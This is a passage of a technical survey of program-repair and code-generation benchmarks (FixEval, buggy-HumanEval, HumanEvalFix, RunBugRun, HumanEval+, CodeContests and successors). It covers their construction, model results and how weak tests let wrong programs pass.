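PLBART's Java figures are inconsistent. 31% of its programs compile, yet its TCA@1, the average share of tests passed, is 40%. A program that doesn't compile passes no tests, so TCA@1 can't exceed the compile rate when both cover the same programs. The two figures come from different sets of programs, but the gap seems too large for sampling to explain, so the PLBART results deserve some caution.

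Some numbers also differ between the paper and its repository, *Official Code for FixEval*. For CodeT5 on Python with the verdict, the repository lists a TCA@1 of 58.75%, while the paper lists 48.75%. For Naive Copy, the repository lists an exact match of 0.03% on Java and 0.73% on Python, while the paper lists zero for both. If the repository's Naive Copy figures are right, a few pairs contain two identical programs, one rejected and one accepted.

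### How much the verdict helps

The verdict raised pass@1 and pass@10 for both models in both languages. CodeT5's pass@1 rose from 8.65% to 10.94% on Java, but by less than half a point on Python. With about 500 pairs, each pass@10 figure has a standard error of around two points, so none of these gains is convincing on its own, but their consistency suggests a real but small benefit.

BLEU hardly changed, and exact match on Java fell from 2.96% to 2.45%. A researcher with only the text-based scores would probably have concluded that the verdict was useless.

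Haque and colleagues looked at programs that the model repaired only when it had the verdict. One program, which calculates the least common multiple of two numbers, multiplies them as `int` values, Java's standard whole numbers. These can't exceed about 2.1 billion, so the product can overflow. The verdict was Wrong Answer, and the model changed the type to `long`, which holds much larger numbers. Without the verdict, the model tended to add valid but irrelevant code in such cases.

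FixEval attributes the difference between the languages to Java's verbosity. Another possibility is that the verdict carries more information in Java. About 10% of the faulty Java programs don't compile, compared with 3% in Python, and the verdict Compilation Error directs the model toward a typing mistake rather than a flaw in the method.

### Which programs were easier to repair

Compilation errors were the easiest to repair. Programs that crashed or ran out of time were much harder, because the solution may require a different algorithm. For instance, a program that tries every combination of inputs may give the right answer and still need a complete rewrite. Haque and colleagues report that the Java sample had 288 programs that gave wrong answers, 76 that failed to compile, 67 that exceeded the time limit and 59 that crashed. About one in six of the faulty programs therefore belonged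 to the easiest group, which raises the overall score.

AtCoder labels the problems in a contest with letters, and Haque and colleagues treated A to E as difficulty levels. The share of successful repairs and TCA both fell from A to E. BLEU and the other text-based scores had no clear trend, which is further evidence that they measure something else. But only 19 pairs in the sample were at level E. The letters are also a rough guide to difficulty, since they rank problems within one contest and AtCoder's contests range from Beginner to Grand.

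Java programs that were already similar to their accepted versions had a higher TCA after repair. Haque and colleagues read this as a sign that small errors are easier to fix, but the result doesn't rule out that such programs passed more tests to begin with. Python programs showed no such pattern.

Haque and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 on FixEval and saw only minor changes, although temperature mattered a great deal on HumanEval. They suggest that the model assigns high probability to most tokens because a repaired program is largely a copy of the faulty one.

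### Repairing a program without knowing its purpose

The contestants who wrote these programs had read the problem, but CodeT5 and PLBART had to infer it from the faulty code, without an example of an input on which the program failed. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that the models often added unnecessary code, and they suspect this was because the models had too little information about the bug and the problem. A model could not determine from the faulty code whether the roller coaster admits riders of exactly K centimetres, but it could guess. Trying `>=` is reasonable after a wrong answer, and the paper's list of successful Python repairs includes one with a changed comparison sign.

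A low score on FixEval is therefore hard to interpret, since the model may have failed to find the bug or may have lacked the information needed to determine what counted as one. *VIBEPASS* (2026), a later repair benchmark, avoids this by giving the model the problem statement. It also compares repair with no test, with a supplied test that exposes the fault, and with a test that the model has to write. A similar comparison on FixEval would show how much of the difficulty comes from the missing context.

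Withholding the problem statement has some merit, because the model then has to work with the contestant's code. The docstrings in Muennighoff and colleagues' repair task let models write a solution without using the faulty function.

Some FixEval pairs are rewrites rather than repairs. A contestant may abandon a rejected program and write a new one from a different idea, and FixEval pairs the two. This does little harm when fixes are checked by running them, because any program that passes the tests counts. It makes text comparison even less useful, since the reference solution may be unrelated to the program the model was given to repair.

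### Were the tests right?

Naive Copy's pass@1 of zero means that every faulty program in the sample failed at least one test, which is good evidence that the tests catch faulty programs.

The opposite check is to run the accepted programs, which should all pass. Haque and colleagues cleaned the tests by hand but do not report doing this. The single rounding tolerance or a different version of Java or Python could make FixEval reject some programs that AtCoder accepted.

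Prenner and Robbes (2023) filtered the same raw material more strictly for *RunBugRun*. They ran all the submissions on all the tests and dropped supposedly accepted programs that failed. They also converted old Python 2 code to Python 3 and removed every program with a syntax error. Their dataset has about 450,000 pairs in eight languages, with more than 30,000 bugs in the test set, labels for the type of bug, and software for running the programs safely. They see FixEval more as a comparison of metrics than as a dataset for others to build on. For a new study of repair, RunBugRun looks like the better choice, unless the study covers compilation errors.

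Online judges' tests accept some wrong programs, and even a perfect copy of those tests would accept them too. *Who Judges the Judge* (2023) examined 541,552 solutions that had passed online judges' tests for 939 problems. For 43.4% of the problems, at least one of these solutions was wrong. Some of FixEval's reference solutions are therefore probably wrong, as are some of the repairs it counts as successes.

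### Contest mistakes and professional ones

Haque and colleagues argue that FixEval is closer to practice than older benchmarks because its bugs can span several lines and its programs must meet time and memory limits. They also concede that contest programs may not reflect the bugs of professional developers. A contestant writes one short file under time pressure and throws it away afterwards. A missing semicolon would rarely need a repair model in a company's code, because the compiler would catch it first. Later researchers often separate professional bugs from contest bugs. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (Jiang, 2025), for example, treats enterprise bugs and bugs in algorithmic assignments as separate scenarios.

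FixEval also contains only faulty inputs, so it doesn't test whether a model can identify which programs need repair, and a model that damages correct programs could still score well. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) tested this ability with 40 C++ submissions for each of 20 contest problems, some correct and some not. When asked to fix bugs, the models damaged correct programs at least as often as they repaired faulty ones.

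### Few results from newer models

Researchers have published very few FixEval scores for models newer than CodeT5. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reuses FixEval's pairs for a completion task rather than for repair. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) evaluates its repair method on APPS, CodeContests and two other collections instead. One reason may be that FixEval's published scores come from a 500-pair sample and two models that soon became outdated, so there is little to compare a new result with.

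The closest substitute is a study by Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, which cites FixEval but uses new data. They collected about 3,000 submissions from seven users of the contest site Codeforces and paired rejected programs with accepted ones. Unlike FixEval, they kept only pairs in which the two programs were at least 60% similar, which removed about 900 submissions and left 567 pairs after further filtering. They measured similarity by lines:

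```
similarity = c / (c + d + a)
```

Here c is the number of lines the two programs share, d the number deleted from the faulty program and a the number added. A 20-line program with one changed line has c = 19, d = 1 and a = 1, so the similarity is 19/21, or 0.90.

The models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, received the problem statement, the verdict and the faulty program. The strongest, GPT-5.1, repaired about 89% of the 356 test pairs when told to make as few changes as possible. CodeT5's 11% on FixEval is not directly comparable, because CodeT5 did not receive the problem statement and FixEval keeps pairs in which the accepted program is really a rewrite rather than a fix. Still, current models would almost certainly score far higher on FixEval than CodeT5 did.

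GPT-5.1 did even better when given only the problem statement, without the faulty program, solving about 96% of the same cases. Repair did better only on the pairs with the smallest human fixes, where it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 93% for writing from scratch. Stoica and colleagues also tried a more elaborate prompt that urged the models to preserve the original code. It generally made the repairs more similar to the faulty programs but less often correct.

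Adding problem statements to FixEval would remove its most obvious flaw but create another. A strong model could score well by discarding the contestant's program and writing a new solution, which would count as a repair if it passed the tests. Alongside the tests, a repair score would need to measure how much code the model changed. Text comparison can measure this if it compares the output with the faulty program instead of the reference solution.

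## 2023: the same problems turned into bug fixing and completion of buggy code

Programmers who use autocomplete have usually written part of a function, which may already contain a bug. Neither HumanEval nor FixEval covers this case, because HumanEval supplies almost no code and FixEval supplies a finished program. In 2023, Dinh and colleagues rebuilt both benchmarks to test it. The same year, other researchers turned HumanEval and CodeNet into new program repair benchmarks.

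### What counts as a bug in unfinished code

It is hard to say whether half a program is wrong, because that depends on how it continues. Dinh and colleagues therefore define a "potential bug". Take the beginning of a correct program, s, and an ending, c, that completes it. A small edit turns s into s′, and it is a potential bug if the old ending no longer works:

```
s  followed by c:   does what the description asks
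s′ followed by c:   does not
```

Suppose the line `balance += op` in `below_zero` has become `balance -= op`. With the original ending, the function returns True for two deposits of 1 and 2, because subtracting them makes the computed balance negative. An ending that checks for `balance > 0` would give the right answer, because the running total now has the wrong sign.

The task allows a model to adapt its ending in this way or correct the earlier line, because the only requirement is a finished program that meets the description. In ordinary completion, the model can only adapt its ending.

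### Building buggy-HumanEval and buggy-FixEval

To build buggy-HumanEval, Dinh and colleagues replaced one operator at a time in HumanEval's reference solutions with its opposite, such as `+` with `-` or `>=` with `<`. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it failed a test. They cut each remaining program off after the altered line, and separately after each later line except the last, so one change could produce several cases. For example, `below_zero` has six lines, with suitable operators on the third and fourth, which give three and two cases respectively.

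The result is 1,896 cases from 107 problems. One problem supplies 180 of them, so scores are averaged within each problem and then across problems. The 107 problems also have longer solutions, averaging 8.2 lines, compared with 2.9 for the HumanEval problems left out.

Buggy-FixEval uses mistakes that contestants really made:

1. The researchers added the problem statements from CodeNet, which FixEval omits, and kept only problems labelled A, usually the easiest in a contest.
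2. From each run of Python submissions that ended in acceptance, they took the accepted program and the last rejected one that had neither crashed nor failed to compile.
3. They compared the first halves of the two programs and kept pairs that differed by fewer than 20 single-character edits. Larger differences were more likely to be rewrites. This left 492 pairs.
4. They read all 492 and removed 200. In 141 of these, the rejected half contained no condition, loop or output, so a model could simply ignore it. In 33 the two halves were equivalent, and in 26 the accepted half was already a full solution.
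5. They joined each rejected first half to the accepted second half and ran the result, to confirm that it failed at least one test.

One of the 292 remaining pairs comes from a problem about plurals in an invented language, where words ending in s take "es" and all others take "s". The contestant stored the word in the variable `s` and compared its last letter with `s` instead of `"s"`. Completed with the accepted code, the program turns "bus" into "buss".

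In 25 of the pairs, the half taken from the rejected program prints a wrong answer for some input no matter what code follows it, so plain completion can't reach 100% on buggy-FixEval.

### Worse than no code at all

Dinh and colleagues tested the open models CodeGen and InCoder, with 100 samples per case. The table gives pass@1 in percent for two sizes of CodeGen. The last three rows show results for attempted remedies.

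| What the model did | buggy-HumanEval, 2B | buggy-HumanEval, 16B | buggy-FixEval, 2B | buggy-FixEval, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the correct beginning | 54.9 | 68.9 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Completed the faulty beginning | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Started again without the beginning | 9.3 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
| Rewrote a suspicious line, then completed | 24.9 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| Completed, then repaired the whole | 23.6 | 24.1 | 4.7 | 7.7 |

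A single wrong operator cut the 2-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 54.9% to 3.1%. With the contestants' mistakes, the rate fell from 37.8% to 4.3%. In both cases the model did better with the half-written code deleted. The 16-billion-parameter model had the same problem.

When the smaller model failed on buggy-HumanEval, it usually had not reacted to the bug. In 90% of these failures, its most common completion was the same for the buggy beginning as for the correct one. Completions written for buggy beginnings produced passing programs 40.8% of the time when attached to the correct beginnings.

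Dinh and colleagues draw the same conclusion from buggy-FixEval, but the results there don't support it, because the same swap raised the score only from 4.3% to 4.6%. If the model had ignored the contestants' mistakes, its endings should have worked with the corrected code. Either the model did respond to the mistakes, but badly, or its endings relied on details of the rejected program that the accepted one lacks.

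The models occasionally adapted. One HumanEval function compares every pair of numbers in a list and uses `!=` to avoid comparing a number with itself. When `==` replaced `!=`, CodeGen wrote `continue` under the faulty condition, which skips comparing a number with itself, and put the real comparison after it.

### Three remedies

Removing the partial code guarantees that the model's input contains no buggy code, but it also discards any useful parts. For the 2-billion-parameter model, removing it closed 12% of the performance gap between buggy and correct partial code on buggy-HumanEval and 13% on buggy-FixEval.

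Rewriting first requires finding the bad line. The method scores each token by subtracting its probability from that of the model's most likely token at that position. If the code has `==` and the model gives it a probability of 0.01 but gives `!=` 0.95, the score is 0.94. InCoder then replaces the line containing the highest-scoring token. On buggy-HumanEval, this method found the right line about 82% of the time and closed 42% of the gap. On buggy-FixEval, it found the right line only 53% of the time and closed 9% of the gap.

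The third remedy lets the model finish the program and then passes it to RealiT, a model that repairs wrong operators, variables and constants. This closed 40% of the gap on buggy-HumanEval and 1% on buggy-FixEval. RealiT was trained on simple artificial changes similar to those in buggy-HumanEval, so its success there is weak evidence that it can repair other kinds of bugs.

Both rewriting methods can also damage correct code, so a coding assistant would need a way to decide when to use them. On correct beginnings from buggy-HumanEval, repairing the code after completion cut the smaller model's score from 54.9% to 27.7%, and rewriting it before completion cut the score to 49.6%.

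There appear to be no published scores on either dataset for models from 2025 or 2026. The 2023 results are a poor guide to current assistants, which can follow instructions and edit earlier lines, whereas CodeGen could only continue the text. GPT-5.1's high repair rate on rejected Codeforces programs suggests that a current model would do far better if it could change the beginning of the program. It is unclear whether it would also do well if it could only add to the code.

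The closest later study is *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), which has models complete code at places where developers once made mistakes. In one example, GPT-3.5 itself introduced the bug by writing the same wrong function call that the developers had later corrected, possibly because its training data contained the old version.

### HumanEval-Java: planted bugs in a known place

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, wanted repair problems that models had not seen in training. They found that a common source of training data contained the entire Defects4J repository, the standard set of bugs from Java projects. They therefore translated HumanEval's 164 solutions and their tests into Java by hand and inserted a bug into each solution. The bugs range from a wrong operator to faulty logic that takes several lines to fix, and each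 occupies one continuous block of lines.

In the default set-up, the task was infilling. The models received the function with the faulty lines removed and had to write new ones, so they did not have to find the bug. CodeGen saw only the code before the gap.

Jiang and colleagues also tried showing the models the faulty lines as a comment. All ten models then fixed 6% to 78% fewer bugs. For example, one function is supposed to swap uppercase and lowercase letters, but its faulty line converts lowercase letters to lowercase. InCoder fixed the function when this line was hidden but copied the line when it was shown.

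Each model had ten attempts per bug, and the researchers manually checked the first program that passed the tests. The table gives the share of bugs fixed correctly by the best model, InCoder-6B, and by the best of four older neural repair tools on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Bugs | InCoder | InCoder, trained further on repairs | Best older tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Java | 164 | 36% | 43% | 13% |
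| QuixBugs | 40 | 38% | 55% | 25% |
| Defects4J 1.2 | 130 | 12% | 32% | 18% |
| Defects4J 2.0, added bugs | 108 | 14% | 26% | 12% |

InCoder's fix rate was almost three times as high on the planted bugs as on the Defects4J bugs. Leaked training data can't easily explain this, because any leak should have helped on Defects4J. But the Defects4J bugs also come from large projects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the type of bug from that of the type of program.

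Later results on HumanEval-Java also need some care. *Decided or Open?* (2026) examined the archived test results of the RepairLLaMA repair project. The archive listed 440 of the 2,849 outputs that exactly matched the stored fix (15.4%) as failures. Scores calculated from such records are too low. They may also be unfair, because on Defects4J the archive listed about a third of GPT-4's exact matches as failures, compared with 2.3% for the project's own model.

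### HumanEvalFix: the same bug in six languages

Muennighoff and colleagues made HumanEvalFix, a program repair benchmark, by planting a bug in every HumanEval solution. It has 984 faulty functions across Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust. Each still runs but fails at least one test. The bug for each problem is as similar as possible across the languages, so the scores can be compared. The table shows the types of bug and GPT-4's success on each in Python when given the tests but no docstring.

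| Type of bug | Number | Example | GPT-4 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing logic | 33 | Leaves out `abs` when measuring a distance | 45.5% |
| Excess logic | 31 | Adds 1 to a correct result | 38.7% |
| Wrong value | 44 | Starts a product at 0 instead of 1 | 50.0% |
| Wrong operator | 25 | `==` for `<` in `below_zero` | 56.0% |
| Wrong variable | 23 | Divides by the mean instead of the length | 43.5% |
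| Wrong function | 8 | Misuses `lower()` | 50.0% |

GPT-4 had the most trouble with bugs that required removing excess code. WizardCoder, an open model, fixed 11% of these bugs, compared with 45% of bugs caused by wrong values. Models often returned the faulty function unchanged or added a new bug.

GPT-4 fixed 47.0% of the Python bugs when given the tests and 88.4% when given the docstring instead. It solved 86.6% of the original HumanEval problems, which include no faulty function. The last two scores differ by three problems, so the faulty code hardly helped when the docstring explained what the function should do. The version with tests is the better measure of repair, although part of its difficulty is working out the function's purpose.

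The results also depended heavily on the prompt's format. StarCoder fixed 8.7% of the Python bugs when told to fix them, and 32.7% when the prompt used a format from its training, a record of a code change with the old code followed by a message and space for the new code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) likewise reports that most models not trained to follow instructions do poorly on HumanEvalFix.

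Later papers have often used the benchmark to compare small open models. In *Every Sample Matters* (2025), Ling-Coder-Lite led models of similar size in Python, C++ and Go. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was ahead of it by 2.43 points in Java and 3.05 in JavaScript, or four and five bugs, which are leads too small to base a choice of model on.

### RunBugRun and FixEval compared

Like FixEval, RunBugRun, by Prenner and Robbes, pairs rejected programs with accepted ones by the same person. It uses the same CodeNet submissions, but the two sets contain rather different bugs.

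| | FixEval | RunBugRun |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 1.36 million | About 450,000 |
| Languages | Java, Python | C, C++, Java, Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Go, PHP |
| Size of the fix | Any, including rewrites | At most six changed tokens |
| Compile errors and programs that are too slow | Included | Removed |
| Source of tests | AtCoder | Problem descriptions, AlphaCode's data, new tests |
| Problems shared by training and test sets | No | Yes |

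The problem descriptions supplied 9,082 tests, only about two per problem. Prenner and Robbes added 331,834 from AlphaCode's dataset, CodeContests. For 111 problems that still had few or no tests, they wrote scripts to generate random inputs and ran 10 to 15 accepted programs on each input. If all the programs agreed, their output became the expected answer. This method takes little work, but the expected answer will be wrong if the accepted programs share a mistake.

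After more than 130 million runs, they dropped tests that fewer than 45% of programs passed or on which more than 12% timed out. This presumably removes broken tests, but it could also remove valid tests that catch a common mistake.

Almost 30% of the bugs need only one changed token. The most common fixes alter the arguments of a function call or the condition of an `if` statement. Prenner and Robbes chose small fixes because repair tools of the time struggled with larger ones. They suggest that the limit on fix size could be raised once tools can fix, say, more than 90% of the bugs. C++ and Python each have more than 100,000 training examples, while PHP and JavaScript have just under 1,000. The test set has at least 1,000 examples in every language.

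RunBugRun's biggest weakness is how it splits its data. A model can train on repairs to a problem and then be tested on the same problem, so a high score from a model trained on RunBugRun may partly reflect knowledge of the problems. Haque and colleagues, by contrast, kept each problem within one set. Prenner and Robbes removed near-duplicates and argue that unseen problems would have been too hard for the models of 2023, but that reason probably no longer applies.

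### Planted bugs and bugs people made

A researcher who plants a bug knows its location and the correct version of the code, can keep each program to a single fault, and can put the same fault into six languages. Planting bugs is also quick. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) describes making 100 faulty Java programs from 50 tasks by altering correct code, and *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) uses language models to plant bugs in bulk.

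Artificial bugs are less varied than real ones. Prenner and Robbes point out that they usually come from a fixed list of changes, and cite earlier work that found them an incomplete substitute for real bugs. Dinh and colleagues note that a contestant's program, by contrast, may have several bugs, mixed with changes that fix nothing. The 82% and 53% success rates for finding the faulty line suggest that an artificial bug can also be unnaturally easy to spot.

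Planted bugs were easier to remedy than contestants' mistakes, but they lowered the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model's score by a larger proportion. When the beginning of the program was faulty, the model kept about 6% of its original score on buggy-HumanEval, compared with 11% on buggy-FixEval. Reversing an operator does a lot of damage, while a rejected contest program may be nearly right. The two datasets also contain different problems, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the bug's origin.

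*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) comes closer with BugSourceBench, which compares bugs from several sources. GPT-5.2 fixed 67.7% of the bugs written by people and 36.2% of those in model-written code that people had edited. It fixed 19.7% of the wrong programs written entirely by Qwen-7B and 17.3% of those written by gpt-oss-20b. Showing GPT-5.2 how the programs behaved on tests raised these last two rates to 44.9% and 50.4%, but did not improve the rate for bugs written by people.

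DebugBench also consists of bugs planted by language models, in programs from the interview-practice site LeetCode. According to Stoica and colleagues, models were better at fixing its syntax and reference errors than its logical ones. The type of mistake may therefore explain part of the gap on BugSourceBench, since a model's wrong program can follow a mistaken idea throughout. GPT-5.2 solved 46.5% of the original BugSourceBench tasks from scratch, so starting from a person's faulty program helped, while starting from another model's usually hurt.

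## 2023 onward: how many wrong programs the tests let through

Repair researchers knew well before HumanEval that a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published patches of three repair tools, which search for a change that passes the tests. It calls a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the defect.

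GenProg was the best known of the three tools, and its developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 defects in open-source programs, with 414 patches. Only 110 of these patches were plausible, and only 5, covering two defects, were correct. Most of the others had passed because the test scripts didn't check the output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. For PHP, GenProg used the patched version of PHP to run the test script, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as a success.

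The plausible patches were hardly better, since 104 of the 110 amounted to deleting something. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed its bug, so removing the feature made the test pass. To demonstrate this, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove code. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. They also added tests that caught GenProg's wrong patches and reran GenProg, which produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none.

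Models don't see HumanEval's tests, so they can't search for a program that fits them. But a wrong program can still pass by luck, and most of the problems have fewer than ten tests.

### A wrong program that passes

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured how often wrong programs pass the tests. They wrote EvalPlus, which adds tests to an existing benchmark, and used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+.

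One of their examples is HumanEval's problem 58. The function `common` should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's version finds the shared elements and sorts them, but then converts them to a set and back into a list:

```python
return list(set(common_elements))
```

A Python set holds items without repeats and doesn't keep them in sorted order. In the standard version of Python, a very small set places each small whole number according to its remainder after division by 8, so the last step sometimes undoes the sorting.

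| Input lists | Right answer | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 and an empty list | empty | empty |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 and 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The first three rows are original HumanEval tests. Their shared elements are all below 8, so they come out in the right order by accident. The fourth row is a HumanEval+ test whose shared elements include 8, which comes out ahead of 1 and 6 because it leaves a remainder of zero when divided by 8.

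### How EvalPlus makes its tests

EvalPlus produces new inputs and leaves the reference solution to determine the right answers:

1. ChatGPT receives the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and a request for interesting new ones. Three such prompts give about 30 starting inputs, or seeds, per problem.
2. A program picks a seed at random and makes a small change that suits its data type, which Liu and colleagues call type-aware mutation. A whole number goes up or down by 1. A string loses, repeats or alters a piece of itself. A list loses, repeats, gains or changes an item.
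3. The program discards inputs that the function isn't meant to handle. For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers wrote explicit conditions for this, such as `n > 0`. Valid new inputs join the seeds, so the program can change them again. It aims for 1,000 new inputs per problem within an hour.
4. The reference solution and the model's program both run on every input. If their outputs differ, the model's program fails.

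Small changes to sensible inputs often produce borderline cases. In `below_zero`, for example, one input is the list 1, 2, -4, 5. Raising -4 to -3 turns an overdraft into a balance of exactly zero, which would catch a program that uses `<=` instead of `<`.

HumanEval+ has 764 tests per problem on average, compared with 9.6 in HumanEval. The 9.6 overstates the number of tests for most HumanEval problems, because four problems compare the model's function with the reference solution on about 100 random inputs. Without these, the average is 7.3.

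Liu and colleagues tested 26 models. The table shows, for some of them, the percentage of problems solved with one program per problem, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 7 |
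| StarCoder | 34.1 | 29.3 | 8 |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9 | 26.8 | 10 |

GPT-4 passed HumanEval's tests on 145 problems, but 20 of those programs (14%) were wrong. With random samples, the largest relative drop was 19.3% in pass@1 and 28.9% in pass@100. A larger drop in pass@100 is expected, since only one of a hundred programs has to pass the tests by luck.

Most of the 764 tests are redundant. Liu and colleagues also made a small version with about 16 tests per problem, on which GPT-4 scored 78.0%, nearly as low as on the full set. The score stayed low mainly because they chose tests that had caught other models' wrong programs. When they chose just enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. Running a line of code is evidently a poor check on whether it is right. *Who Judges the Judge* found the same on contest problems, where the judges' tests ran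 every line of 88.2% of the wrong programs that the judges accepted.

HumanEval+ was still in use in 2026. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to measure correctness, and *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) uses it as the easier of two benchmarks, with only 20 to 30 tests per problem.

### Faulty reference solutions

This method works only if the reference solutions are right. Liu and colleagues wrote their own solution to every HumanEval problem, compared its outputs with the original's, and found defects in 18 of the 164 original solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

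Problem 124 asks whether a date is valid. Its reference solution contains this condition for rejecting a date:

```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
```

The condition should apply only to the four months with 30 days. But Python groups `and` before `or`, so this line in OpenAI's own solution rejects any date with a day above 30, including 31 December 1999. Brackets around the last two comparisons would fix it.

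This mistake probably had little effect on HumanEval scores, because none of the original tests exposed it and a correct program from a model would pass the same tests as the faulty reference. In HumanEval+, however, every correct program would have failed any test with a date on the 31st if the old solution had remained the reference, so Liu and colleagues replaced all the references.

### DeepMind's estimates, and what they depend on

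A year before EvalPlus, DeepMind estimated how often programs that passed the tests were wrong. For *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, its researchers took 50 problems from each of several collections, all of which a 1-billion-parameter model had solved according to the tests, and read one passing program for each problem.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
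|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.77 | 30% | – |
| APPS | 20.99 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, before new tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

These figures are rough because each row covers only 50 programs. The 30% for HumanEval represents 15 programs and has a standard error of about 6 points. The model also had different numbers of attempts, with 200 at each HumanEval problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem. More attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass by luck, which makes the 4% for CodeContests more impressive.

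The last column is less reassuring. In the final version of CodeContests, 42% of the passing programs gave right answers but used a method too slow for the problem's limits. (He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, give 46% for this group, but that figure includes the wrong programs.)

DeepMind's 30% for HumanEval is about twice the 14% for GPT-4. Part of the reason is probably that its model was much weaker. DeepMind's rate is the share of passing programs that are wrong, and this depends on the model as well as on the tests. Suppose some tests accept every correct program and reject 90% of wrong ones, and two models write 1,000 programs each (these are made-up numbers):

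| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 90 | 10 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 47% | 1.1% |

The tests are equally good in both columns, but a weak model produces far more wrong programs for them to catch. The rates from 2022 therefore probably overstate the problem for current models on the same tasks, unless strong models' mistakes are also harder to catch.

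Recent measurements on contest problems are lower. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked repairs to programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. Of 216 repairs that passed the tests but differed from the stored fix, 4 (1.9%) were wrong. The paper also cites a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 programs written from scratch.

### Better tests for contest problems

DeepMind reduced the rate on CodeContests from 62% to 4% in two ways. It made new inputs by randomly changing existing ones, for example by altering numbers or swapping characters, and kept an input if 30 correct programs gave the same output for it. It also dropped problems from its validation and test sets if they had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or if all their tests had the same answer, since a program could pass those by printing that answer, such as YES, every time.

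Randomly changing a test input can break the problem's rules. For example, a problem may ask for an order in which to do tasks, some of which depend on others, and state that these dependencies never form a loop. If a changed input contains a loop, no correct answer exists. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% obeyed the rules.

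They then measured two rates for each problem, using 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts. The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong programs that they reject. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, CodeContests accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs. One cause was invalid tests. The other was that CodeContests accepted only one right answer, even though many problems have several. DeepMind's check could not have revealed this, because it covered only programs that had passed.

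Wang and colleagues used two language-model agents to replace the tests. One agent writes a program that generates inputs, and the other writes a program that checks those inputs against the problem's rules and reports any violations to the first agent. A third agent writes checkers for problems with several right answers. Even a version with a quarter as many tests as CodeContests had over 80% more problems on which both rates were high.

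Catching slow programs takes special inputs. He and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately. In a random tree the paths are short, so the program finishes in time, but if 100,000 nodes form a single chain, it needs about five billion steps. They therefore prompt a model to generate flawed solutions to each problem and then write programs that produce inputs on which those solutions would fail. Together with three more ordinary kinds of input, this raised the share of passing programs that were actually correct by about 11 percentage points over existing tests.

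Adding a test can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but correct programs will fail a faulty test. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added generated tests to 257 problems. Fewer wrong programs then passed on 120 of them, but on 134, some programs previously counted as correct failed. Some of those programs were wrong, and others failed because the new tests were faulty.

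*CodeContests-O* (2026) repeatedly revises its tests based on which programs pass. Its tests reject 90.9% of wrong programs, compared with 81.5% for the original CodeContests, but they also reject almost 11% of programs labelled correct. Xie and colleagues object that this method assumes the judge's verdicts are correct. If a new test exposes a wrong program that the judge had accepted, the method treats the test as wrong and changes it. *AetherCode* (2025) combined generated tests with the work of human experts. Its tests classified every program in its collection correctly, though new programs may contain mistakes not found in that collection.

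Writing such tests has become much easier to automate. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), GPT-4.1 exposed 36.5% of faulty programs and Qwen3-32B 43.8%. A year later, Xie and colleagues gave five coding agents a problem statement and one correct solution, and let each write up to 50 inputs per problem. These inputs caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of the programs that AtCoder had rejected for reasons other than speed. AtCoder's own tests caught 93.6% when the researchers reran them, and random inputs did about 11 points worse. The two studies set different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the difference in tasks alone can't explain such a large improvement.

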